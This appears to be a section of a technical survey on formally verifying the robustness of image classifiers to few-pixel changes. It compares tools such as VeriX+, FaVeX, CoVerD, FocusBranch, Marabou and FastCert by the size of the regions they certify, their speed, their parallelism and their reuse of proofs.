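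One pass over the pixels is enough if every check gets a definite answer. Suppose the check finds a counterexample when pixel i is added to the current region B. That image differs from the original only at i and at pixels in B. The final region contains all of B, so the image is also a counterexample to the final region with i added. A check that times out doesn't produce a counterexample, so this argument no longer applies. VeriX then keeps the pixel fixed, which is safe but may make the region smaller than necessary.

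VeriX tries to free the least sensitive pixels first. It measures sensitivity by the drop in the network's confidence when a pixel turns black or, on MNIST, when its brightness x becomes 1 − x. Each freed pixel may usually change by at most 5% of the brightness range on MNIST and 0.5% on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs with 1,024 pixels each. The region therefore combines two threat models, since only some pixels change and each changes by at most ε. Its size is not comparable with that of the 34-pixel regions in earlier sections, because the pixels in those regions may take any value.

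Wu and colleagues tested two orders and two verifiers. The complete verifier was Marabou, with a limit of 300 seconds per check.

| Order | Verifier | MNIST: pixels freed | Time | GTSRB: pixels freed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least sensitive first | Marabou | 603.4 | 175 s | 667.0 | 854 s |
| Random | Marabou | 489.8 | 157 s | 640.5 | 814 s |
| Least sensitive first | DeepPoly | 453.2 | 106 s | 638.8 | 858 s |
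| Random | DeepPoly | 316.6 | 100 s | 623.8 | 816 s |

On MNIST, the choice of order and verifier can almost double the average size of the certified region. The differences are smaller on GTSRB, where the permitted change is so slight that simple bounds usually suffice.

The time also grows with the size of the network. With DeepPoly and ε = 3%, a traffic-sign network with about 106,000 ReLUs took 8.5 seconds per check and almost two and a half hours per image.

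#### Better orders and batches of pixels

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeriX+, which improves the order by taking ε into account. For each pixel, VeriX+ computes a lower bound on the correct label's score when only that pixel varies, by up to ε. It puts the pixels with the highest bounds first.

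VeriX+ also tests pixels in batches. If half of the pixels pass together, it frees them all and tests the other half. If a batch fails, it splits the batch and tries again. When every check gives a definite answer, this produces the same region as testing pixels one by one in the same order. It takes two checks if every pixel can be freed, but up to 1,567 for an MNIST image if none can, about twice as many as one-by-one testing.

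The next table compares the two tools with ε = 5% on MNIST and 1% on the other datasets. The averages cover the first 100 test images, excluding those on which every pixel could vary.

| Network | Pixels freed, VeriX | Pixels freed, VeriX+ | Time, VeriX | Time, VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 597.3 | 604.5 | 92 s | 28 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 678.3 | 683.2 | 439 s | 42 s |
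| GTSRB, fully connected | 494.6 | 690.4 | 615 s | 150 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 455.0 | 668.2 | 1,898 s | 251 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 435.1 | 558.2 | 438 s | 239 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 359.2 | 470.5 | 1,617 s | 371 s |

VeriX+ finds larger regions because of the new order, and most of its speedup comes from the batches. On the convolutional GTSRB network, batches reduced the time from 1,431 to 251 seconds with the order unchanged. VeriX+ also checks the most likely rival labels first, so a failing check ends sooner.

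#### Telling timeouts from counterexamples

VeriX+ treats "unknown" as a failure, as VeriX does, so the pixels it leaves fixed can include many that the verifier could not decide. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports results for the standard search on a convolutional network with 230,000 ReLUs, allowing 60 seconds per check. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the search left an average of 452 pixels fixed after four hours per image. All of them were undecided, and the search found no counterexamples. On CIFAR-10, it left an average of 731 pixels fixed after seven hours, again all undecided and with no counterexamples. Each average covers only three images, but a smaller network gave the same result on ten.

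FaVeX therefore sorts the pixels into those it certifies, those it leaves undecided and those with a counterexample. It lets undecided pixels vary in all later checks, which enlarges the set of images each check covers and makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same MNIST images, it found counterexamples for 207 pixels, left 249 undecided and took 74 minutes.

The drawback for an analyst who wants the largest region is that a counterexample can now depend on changes to undecided pixels, so it does not prove that the pixel being tested must stay out of the certified region. De Palma and colleagues give an example with nine inputs in which the standard search certifies input 8, but the new search finds a counterexample that also involves the undecided input 7. The new search then leaves input 8 out of a region it could have joined, although their definition requires that no input can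 be added. In the MNIST experiment, the certified region shrank only slightly, from 332 to 327 pixels.

Batches do not always help on such large networks. On the MNIST images, binary search took 9,165 seconds and one-by-one search took 7,980, because more than half of the pixels could not be added to the region and most batches failed. FaVeX uses batches only until a single pixel fails, then continues one by one. It also starts each attack from the image that came closest to fooling the network in the previous check and varies only the new pixels. This shortcut alone cut the batch search from 9,116 to 5,407 seconds, which suggests that much of the time was spent on checks just beyond the boundary.

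The order matters even more in these tests than in the original ones. On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs and ε = 0.1, VeriX's order freed 172 of the 1,024 pixels, while three orders based on bounds each freed 734 to 737.

#### Choosing many pixels at once

*FAME* frees pixels without following a fixed order. It computes one linear bound on the margin, in which every pixel has a contribution, and frees as many pixels as it can without their total contribution exceeding the margin's reserve. Testing each pixel separately and freeing all that pass would be unsound, since two pixels may be harmless alone and still change the answer together. With a single rival label, the best choice is to free the pixels with the smallest contributions first. With several rivals, a pixel may have a small contribution for one label and a large one for another, and the problem becomes NP-hard. FAME uses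 a fast approximate rule, then recomputes the bounds with the freed pixels and repeats.

On a convolutional MNIST network with ε = 5%, FAME freed 662 pixels in 5.6 seconds, while VeriX+ freed 624 in 57 seconds. On a fully connected GTSRB network with ε = 1%, FAME was ten times as fast as VeriX+ but freed fewer pixels (691 compared with 711).

Another approach shrinks the network instead of the number of checks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) merges neurons that behave alike. The smaller network returns intervals that contain the original network's scores, so a proof on the smaller network also holds for the original. If the proof fails, the original might still be certifiable, so the method repeats the check on a somewhat larger network.

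### Predicting the next step

Binary search uses only whether each check passes or fails, even though a bound of −0.01 is much closer to passing than a bound of −50. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) presents VeeP, which uses the size of the bound to decide how much to verify next. VeeP certifies changes to features such as brightness, contrast or hue, where one number, δ, describes how much the whole image has changed.

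VeeP cuts the range of δ into pieces and passes them to GPUPoly one after another. Large pieces mean fewer checks but are more likely to fail. From the latest checks, VeeP fits two curves. The first estimates the lower bound on the margin for a piece of length δ, and the second estimates the length certified per second:

$$S(\delta)=a+b\,e^{\gamma\delta},\qquad V(\delta)=c\,\delta\,e^{-\beta\delta}$$

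VeeP then chooses the δ with the highest V for which S is still positive. Setting the derivative of V to zero gives δ = 1/β, which is 0.05 if β = 20. But if the margin curve is $1.6-0.1\,e^{100\delta}$, it reaches zero at δ = ln(16)/100 ≈ 0.028, so VeeP would choose a piece slightly shorter than that. After a success, VeeP moves on from the end of the certified piece, and after a failure it tries a shorter one. It stops when a piece of the minimum length fails.

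With a 90-minute limit, VeeP certified on average at least 96% of the largest certifiable range, in 29 minutes. Repeated halving reached 74% in 54 minutes, and splitting the range into pieces of equal length reached 73% in 62 minutes. VeeP took only 1.2 times as long as an ideal method that knows the best length of every piece in advance.

This prediction should also work for pixel regions. An analyst could record the margin bound at several values of k, fit a curve, and next check a value of k just below where the curve crosses zero. The fit would be rougher, because a single influential pixel can make the bound drop suddenly.

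Proofs for separate groups of pixels cannot be joined the way proofs for separate brightness ranges can. Proofs for brightness changes from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 0.2 together cover the range from 0 to 0.2, but proofs for pixels 1–34 and pixels 35–68 do not cover an attack that changes both pixel 1 and pixel 50. The analyst could instead divide a region by pixel values, but halving the range of each of 34 pixels produces 2³⁴ boxes, or about 17 billion.

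### A separate range for each pixel

A region can give each pixel $i$ its own limit $\varepsilon_i$ on how much it can change, from 0 for a fixed pixel to 1 for a fully free one. The region is still a box. *AutoSpec* (2024), which generates specifications for networks from data, uses boxes with a separate interval for each input, partly because verifiers handle them efficiently.

For a linear margin c with weights $w_i$, the proof succeeds if

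$$\sum_i |w_i|\,\varepsilon_i < c$$

so the pixels share a budget. With c = 1 and weights of 0.5 and 5, a common limit must stay below 0.18. Separate limits can come close to 1 for the first pixel and 0.1 for the second, which makes the box three times as large in area. This is the best possible split by area, because the product of the limits is highest when each pixel uses the same share of the budget. Maximising the sum of the limits would favour the pixels with the smallest weights. "Largest" therefore has no single meaning once the ranges differ.

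The same choice arises in VeeP when there are several features. VeeP takes them in order, extending the range of the first as far as possible before extending the range of the second.

VeriX can also draw a map that colours each pixel by the largest ε at which the search freed it. For one handwritten 0, some pixels could take any value, while others could not change by even 5%. Each colour comes from a separate certificate, so letting all the pixels vary over their own ranges at once needs its own check. Suppose the margin is 1 and two black pixels have weights of 0.9 and 2. The first can safely vary fully on its own, and both can safely vary by 0.3 together. But if the first varies fully and the second by 0.3, the margin can fall by 1.5, which is enough to change the classification.

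### What a certificate for a chosen region covers

A large certified region can make a classifier look safer than it is. The 603 pixels that VeriX freed on MNIST are 77% of the image, but a region of that size contains only 35% of all sets of four pixels. For those sets, the certificate covers changes of at most 5%, and it does not cover a change to any pixel outside the region.

The selection also favours the defender, because searches that begin with the least influential pixels leave out the ones an attacker would want. CoVerD's success rates come from randomly sampled regions, so they indicate how a typical region of a given size behaves, which a region built from the easiest pixels does not.

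Choosing the region by saliency, a ranking of pixels by their apparent importance, provides no proof either. Wu and colleagues tested Anchors, a method that selects parts of an image that seem sufficient for its label. They kept those parts and replaced the rest with content from other images in the same dataset, 1,000 times per explanation. Only 37 of 100 MNIST explanations and 15 of 100 GTSRB explanations preserved the label every time. The minimal pixel sets in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) guarantee the label only when all other pixels have one particular baseline value, whereas a region certificate covers every permitted way of filling the region.

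A certificate is most useful when the analyst chose the region for a reason unrelated to the proof, such as a known defect in a camera sensor. The size of the largest region can still help compare images if the network, order, verifier and ε stay the same. On a fully connected MNIST network, VeriX+ had to keep an average of 177 pixels fixed for correctly classified images and 399 for misclassified ones. Wu and colleagues used the number of fixed pixels and the network's confidence to predict whether a classification was correct, and were right for 82% of the test images.

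## Running checks in parallel and reusing proofs

Coverings and tighter bounds reduce the number of checks a verifier must make. A verifier can also save time by running many checks at once or by reusing part of one proof in another. These two methods speed up verification by at most a roughly constant factor, while each extra pixel multiplies the number of pixel sets by more than a hundred.

A tool can run checks in parallel by sending separate regions to separate processors, checking many regions together on one graphics processor (GPU), or splitting one hard region among several workers.

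### Separate regions on separate GPUs

The blocks of a covering can be checked independently, so they are easy to divide among GPUs. CoVerD numbers the blocks and gives block j to the GPU whose number is the remainder when j is divided by the number of GPUs. With eight GPUs, numbered 0 to 7, GPU 3 gets blocks 3, 11, 19 and so on. Each GPU generates its own blocks, runs GPUPoly on them and refines those that fail, without waiting for the others.

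For the MNIST image used earlier to compare two coverings at t = 4, the covering has 292,561 blocks, or about 36,570 per GPU. According to *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, CoVerD called GPUPoly 659,326 times on this image, and more than half of those calls came from refinement. At 16 to 17 milliseconds per call, one GPU would need about three hours. Eight GPUs took 23.5 minutes, so splitting the work made it nearly eight times faster. The rule doesn't account for how hard each block is, but with so many blocks per GPU the differences probably average out.

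The gain is small compared with the growth in pixel sets. Going from t to t + 1 changed pixels in an image of v pixels multiplies the number of sets by

$$\binom{v}{t+1}\Big/\binom{v}{t}=\frac{v-t}{t+1}$$

For a 784-pixel image, the number of sets of t pixels grows by a factor of 156 from t = 4 to t = 5 and by about 130 from t = 5 to t = 6. If the work grew at the same rate, a task that occupies eight GPUs at t = 4 would need 1,248 GPUs at t = 5 and about 162,000 at t = 6 to finish in the same time.

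Coverings reduce this growth considerably. The next table compares the growth in the number of pixel sets with the growth in CoVerD's average number of GPUPoly checks per robust image. The ranges span the networks tested at both values of t.

| Step | Growth in pixel sets | Growth in checks |
|---|---|---|
| t = 3 to 4 | 195-fold | 17- to 74-fold |
| t = 4 to 5 | 156-fold | 4- to 14-fold |
| t = 5 to 6 | 130-fold | 3.4-fold (one network) |

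The last column understates the growth for a given image, because the averages include fewer hard images as t rises. If the blocks stayed at about 34 pixels, each extra changed pixel would multiply the size of the covering by about 23. Eight GPUs would then take almost three times as long at t = 5 as one GPU does at t = 4.

### Many regions in one batch

A GPU can perform thousands of multiplications at once, and a single check on a small network leaves much of that capacity idle. Batching uses more of it by multiplying the network's weight matrices with the coefficients of many regions in one operation. FocusBranch bounds 800 focus sets at a time on fully connected networks and 400 on most convolutional ones. On its largest network, it bounds only five at a time, probably because each one needs so much memory.

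FocusBranch uses batches and four GPUs, so its lead over other tools could come from better branching or better use of the hardware. To separate the two, Deng and colleagues reran FocusBranch and CoVerD with top-t bounds under the original time limits, but on one GPU with one worker and one region at a time. They used t = 3 for the largest network and the CIFAR-10 network, and t = 5 and t = 6 for the others.

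Without parallelism, FocusBranch verified 432 cases and CoVerD with top-t bounds verified 352. On the cases both verified, FocusBranch was 2.9 times as fast. The table compares these results with the earlier parallel runs. It omits the CIFAR-10 network, on which neither tool verified anything without parallelism.

| Networks | FocusBranch, parallel | FocusBranch, not parallel | CoVerD with top-t bounds, parallel | CoVerD with top-t bounds, not parallel |
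|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 567 | 292 | 249 | 197 |
| Convolutional | 449 | 140 | 264 | 155 |
| Total | 1,016 | 432 | 513 | 352 |

FocusBranch was also 5.5 times as fast as CoVerD with top-t bounds on fully connected networks. Better branching helped more than extra hardware on the first four of these networks, where FocusBranch verified 268 cases with one GPU and no batches, while CoVerD with top-t bounds verified 201 with four GPUs.

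Without parallelism, FocusBranch verified slightly fewer cases than CoVerD on convolutional networks and was only 1.1 times as fast, compared with 11.5 times when both tools ran in parallel. Deng and colleagues conclude that its speedup on these networks came mainly from batching. This fits how the search works, since FocusBranch almost always starts at level t on convolutional networks and then divides the ball much as CoVerD does. On the largest network, however, FocusBranch verified seven of the nine cases even without parallelism, while CoVerD with top-t bounds verified two.

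The test slightly exaggerates the effect of batching, because FocusBranch also planned its search from far fewer samples. On fully connected networks, for example, it sampled at most 400 nodes per level with the smallest possible focus set, instead of 20,000. Small differences between the tools are also unreliable. On one network at t = 5, FocusBranch verified 15 cases and CoVerD with top-t bounds verified 18, but in a second run they verified 18 and 12. Both tools plan from measured running times, and when several plans look almost equally fast, random variation in the timings determines which one they choose. A later version of FocusBranch fits smooth curves to the measurements, which made it choose the same plan every time in repeated tests.

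### One hard region split among workers

Sending regions to different processors doesn't help if one region takes hours and all the others have finished. For such cases, Marabou can divide a single problem. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) describes its method, split-and-conquer.

Marabou first divides the problem into subproblems, each with a time limit, which workers try to solve in parallel. If a subproblem reaches its limit, Marabou divides it again and allows more time for each part, so more of the effort goes to the harder parts. It stops when one worker finds a counterexample or when the workers have proved every part.

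Marabou can divide a problem in two ways, one of which is to split the range of an input. In an example from *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), an input between 0 and 4 becomes two cases, from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4. This works well only when there are few inputs, and *Marabou 2.0* (2024) uses it by default only for ten or fewer. That would include a region of ten grayscale pixels or three colour pixels, but not one of 34 pixels.

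For larger regions, Marabou splits on the state of a neuron, as branch-and-bound does. Wu, Ozdemir and their coauthors choose the neuron by its polarity, which measures how evenly zero divides its input interval. Splitting a neuron with the interval [−1, 1] tends to produce two cases that are about equally hard. With [−0.1, 1.9], the "on" case is likely to be almost as hard as the original problem, so giving the other case to a second worker saves little time.

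Marabou also has a portfolio mode, in which all workers try the same problem with different random seeds. This can help when the running time varies a lot with the seed, but it doesn't divide the work among the workers.

Splitting and batching can be combined. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that a GPU can bound many branch-and-bound subproblems at once, and α,β-CROWN works this way. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that α,β-CROWN came first using a GPU, and Marabou came third using split-and-conquer on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. The tools also differ in their bounds and solvers, so the ranking is weak evidence about parallelism.

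A network too large for one GPU's memory can be split across several GPUs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) tests two ways of doing this. Dividing both the weights and the bound coefficients between two GPUs roughly halves the peak memory but loosens the bounds. Dividing only the weights saves 34% to 39% of the peak memory on wide fully connected networks and leaves the bounds unchanged. Both methods make it possible to check larger networks, but neither reduces the number of regions to check.

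### Proof templates

All the regions around an image share that original image and pass through the same network, so their proofs often overlap. Fischer and colleagues use this overlap to skip the later layers in many checks.

The method relies on templates. A template gives an interval for each neuron in an intermediate layer. The verifier has already proved that the rest of the network gives the right label whenever every neuron's value lies within its interval. To check a new region, the verifier computes bounds up to that layer. If every neuron's bounds lie inside its template interval, the region is robust and the check ends there.

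Suppose the layer has two neurons with outputs a and b, and the margin is 5 − a − b. The template allows a from 0 to 2 and b from 0 to 2.5, so the margin is at least 0.5.

- One region gives a in [0.4, 1.5] and b in [0, 2.2]. Both intervals fit, so the verifier needs no further computation.
- Another gives a in [0, 2.3] and b in [0, 1]. The first interval is too wide, so the verifier continues through the remaining layers and finds a margin of at least 1.7.

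A failed match therefore costs time but never a proof.

#### Where templates come from

Fischer and colleagues make templates from L-infinity balls, even when the regions to be checked are patches. A binary search finds a large ε for which the verifier can certify the ball around the image. The verifier then encloses the ball's possible values at the chosen layer in intervals. These can be looser than the original bounds, so the proof may no longer work. A second binary search therefore rescales the intervals until the proof works. The method gets several templates by dividing the image into parts and letting only one part vary at a time.

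Such a template can cover a patch because the two can produce similar values deeper in the network, even though a patch can turn a black pixel white and a small L-infinity ball cannot. On an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, Fischer and colleagues found that the template from the ball with ε = 0.1 covered 61% of 2×2 patches at the first layer and 83% at the fifth. They suggest that this is because bounds loosen from layer to layer, which widens the template, and because later layers keep less information about individual pixels.

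For 2×2 patches, templates made verification between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. The speedup depends on how many patches match a template. On networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, one template at the second layer covered 85.6% of the patch positions on MNIST but only 27.1% on CIFAR-10.

Convolutional networks are harder to speed up with templates. A template can cover a region only if it allows some variation in every neuron that the region affects. A change to part of the image spreads to all neurons at once in a fully connected network, but stays local for several layers in a convolutional one. A template made from one part of the image may therefore match patches elsewhere only in late layers, where little work remains to skip.

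### When a template saves time

Das and colleagues express the speedup from templates as

$$S=\frac{1}{1+c-\rho_k\,(1-k/L)},\qquad c=\frac{m}{r}\,\lambda+\frac{m\,\eta}{\nu L}$$

Here L is the number of layers, k is the layer with the templates, m is the number of templates, r is the number of regions and $\rho_k$ is the share of regions that match a template. Creating a template takes λ times as long as a full check, and comparing a region with one template takes time η. The formula assumes that every layer takes the same time ν. The two terms of c are the time spent creating templates and the time spent comparing regions with them, and $\rho_k(1-k/L)$ is the time saved, all as shares of the time without templates.

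We can apply it to the two match rates above, with seven layers and templates at the second. We assume the overheads c add up to 0.1. On MNIST, the saving is 0.856 × 5/7 = 0.61, and the speedup is 1/(1.1 − 0.61), or about 2. On CIFAR-10, the saving is only 0.19 and the speedup 1.1. If no region matched, verification would take 10% longer than without templates.

The formula also implies that S cannot exceed L/k, because the verifier must still compute the first k layers even if templates add no computation and every region matches. With seven layers, this limit is 3.5 for templates at the second layer and 1.75 at the fourth. Templates at later layers usually match more often, but each match saves less computation.

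#### Jointly stable neurons

A good template has to be wide enough to cover many regions and narrow enough to be provable. Das and colleagues explain why these goals conflict in terms of unstable neurons, whose input intervals contain both negative and positive values. A neuron that is unstable for one region is also unstable for any template that covers that region. A template that covers many regions therefore has all of their unstable neurons, and each one loosens the proof.

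To measure this, they count a neuron as jointly stable at level p if it is stable in at least a share p of the regions:

$$\text{JSN}_p=\frac{\text{number of neurons stable in at least a share } p \text{ of the regions}}{\text{number of neurons in the layer}}$$

If a layer has ten neurons and each of five regions makes a different pair of them unstable, every neuron is stable in exactly four of the five regions. JSN is therefore 100% at p = 0.8 but zero at p = 1. A template that covers all five regions has ten unstable neurons, compared with two for each region alone, and may be impossible to prove.

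Das and colleagues measured joint stability on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with six training methods per dataset, using fully connected networks with seven layers of 200 neurons. They tested 100 images per network and three kinds of changes:

- random sets of 1 to 30 pixels, with 1,000 regions per image
- 2×2 patches
- small rotations combined with changes in contrast and brightness, on MNIST only

In most cases, joint stability in the first layer fell quickly as p rose, and few regions matched a template there. Both measures were higher in later layers. Certified training tended to raise the match rate, even when it targeted L-infinity balls rather than pixel regions.

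Joint stability does not guarantee a match. In the CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary or adversarial training, many early neurons were stable in nearly all regions, yet few regions matched. A neuron can stay active throughout two regions even when no single provable template contains its intervals for both.

### FastCert

The best layers and number of templates vary from network to network, and sometimes it is faster to use none. Das and colleagues built FastCert to decide this for each image. It creates one, two or four templates at each candidate layer and compares them with 200 sampled regions. It uses a layer only if the match rate is high enough to repay the costs c:

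$$\rho_k\ \ge\ \frac{c}{1-k/L}$$

With seven layers and an overhead of 0.1, the second layer needs a match rate of 14% and the sixth needs 70%. If no layer qualifies, FastCert turns templates off.

The tests used the same CoVerD regions for t = 3 as the earlier comparison of DeepZ and intervals, along with regions from Calzone. These regions are harder to match than small patches because many pixels can change at once. The earlier method always used one template at the second and third layers. FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as that method, and faster in 46 of 48 configurations. The reported speedups over using no templates average 1.24 for FastCert and about 1.1 for the earlier method.

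The next table gives some of the results for CoVerD's regions, checked with DeepZ. Speedups are relative to verification without templates.

| Dataset and training | Matched, earlier method | Speedup | Matched, FastCert | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, against patches, large network | 89.2% | 1.88 | 98.7% | 2.04 |
| MNIST, ordinary | 62.8% | 1.25 | 93.5% | 1.34 |
| MNIST, on adversarial examples | 0.4% | 0.89 | 86.5% | 1.09 |
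| MNIST, against patches, convolutional | 69.3% | 1.02 | 72.3% | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10, against patches, large network | 54.3% | 1.37 | 75.4% | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.0% | 0.91 | 0.0% | 1.00 |

On the MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, FastCert matched 86.5% of the regions but saved little time, presumably because the matches came in late layers. On the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, it helped mainly by turning templates off, which avoided a 9% slowdown.

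The speedup for a full few-pixel verification would probably be smaller than these figures, because Das and colleagues measured only the incomplete checks, not the exact solver, which templates do not accelerate. Even their largest measured speedup, 2.1 times, would make verification at most 17 times faster when combined with eight GPUs. This is less than the 23-fold growth of a covering with 34-pixel blocks when t rises by one.

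### Verifying similar images together

Templates speed up incomplete verifiers. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) applies a similar idea to exact verification and across different images. Its tool, BaVerLy, was built and tested for L-infinity balls, where each image needs one check and an analyst wants results for a whole test set.

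BaVerLy groups images of the same class that switch on similar sets of neurons. It bounds each image's ball separately up to an intermediate layer, then builds one MILP for the rest of the network. Extra binary variables select which ball the values at that layer come from. If the solver finds no misclassification, every ball in the group is robust. Otherwise, the solution identifies one suspect ball, which BaVerLy checks separately while the others continue together.

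Larger groups share more work, but they also widen the intervals in later layers and create more unstable neurons. BaVerLy therefore learns the group size as it runs, by recording how many images per second it settles at each size. This made it 2.5 times as fast as when it chose sizes at random.

On sets of 100 images of the same class, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying the images one by one. At best, it cut the time from 23.6 hours to 5.8. On mixed sets of the first 100 test images, where fewer images are alike, the speedup ranged from 1.4 to 2.6.

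BaVerLy would need a different way to group few-pixel regions. It groups regions by the neurons that their original images activate, which are the same for all regions around one image. Grouping would also only help with regions that reach the exact solver. On most of CoVerD's MNIST networks, robust images needed almost no solver calls on average, but on its CIFAR-10 network they needed about 1,900 each at t = 3.
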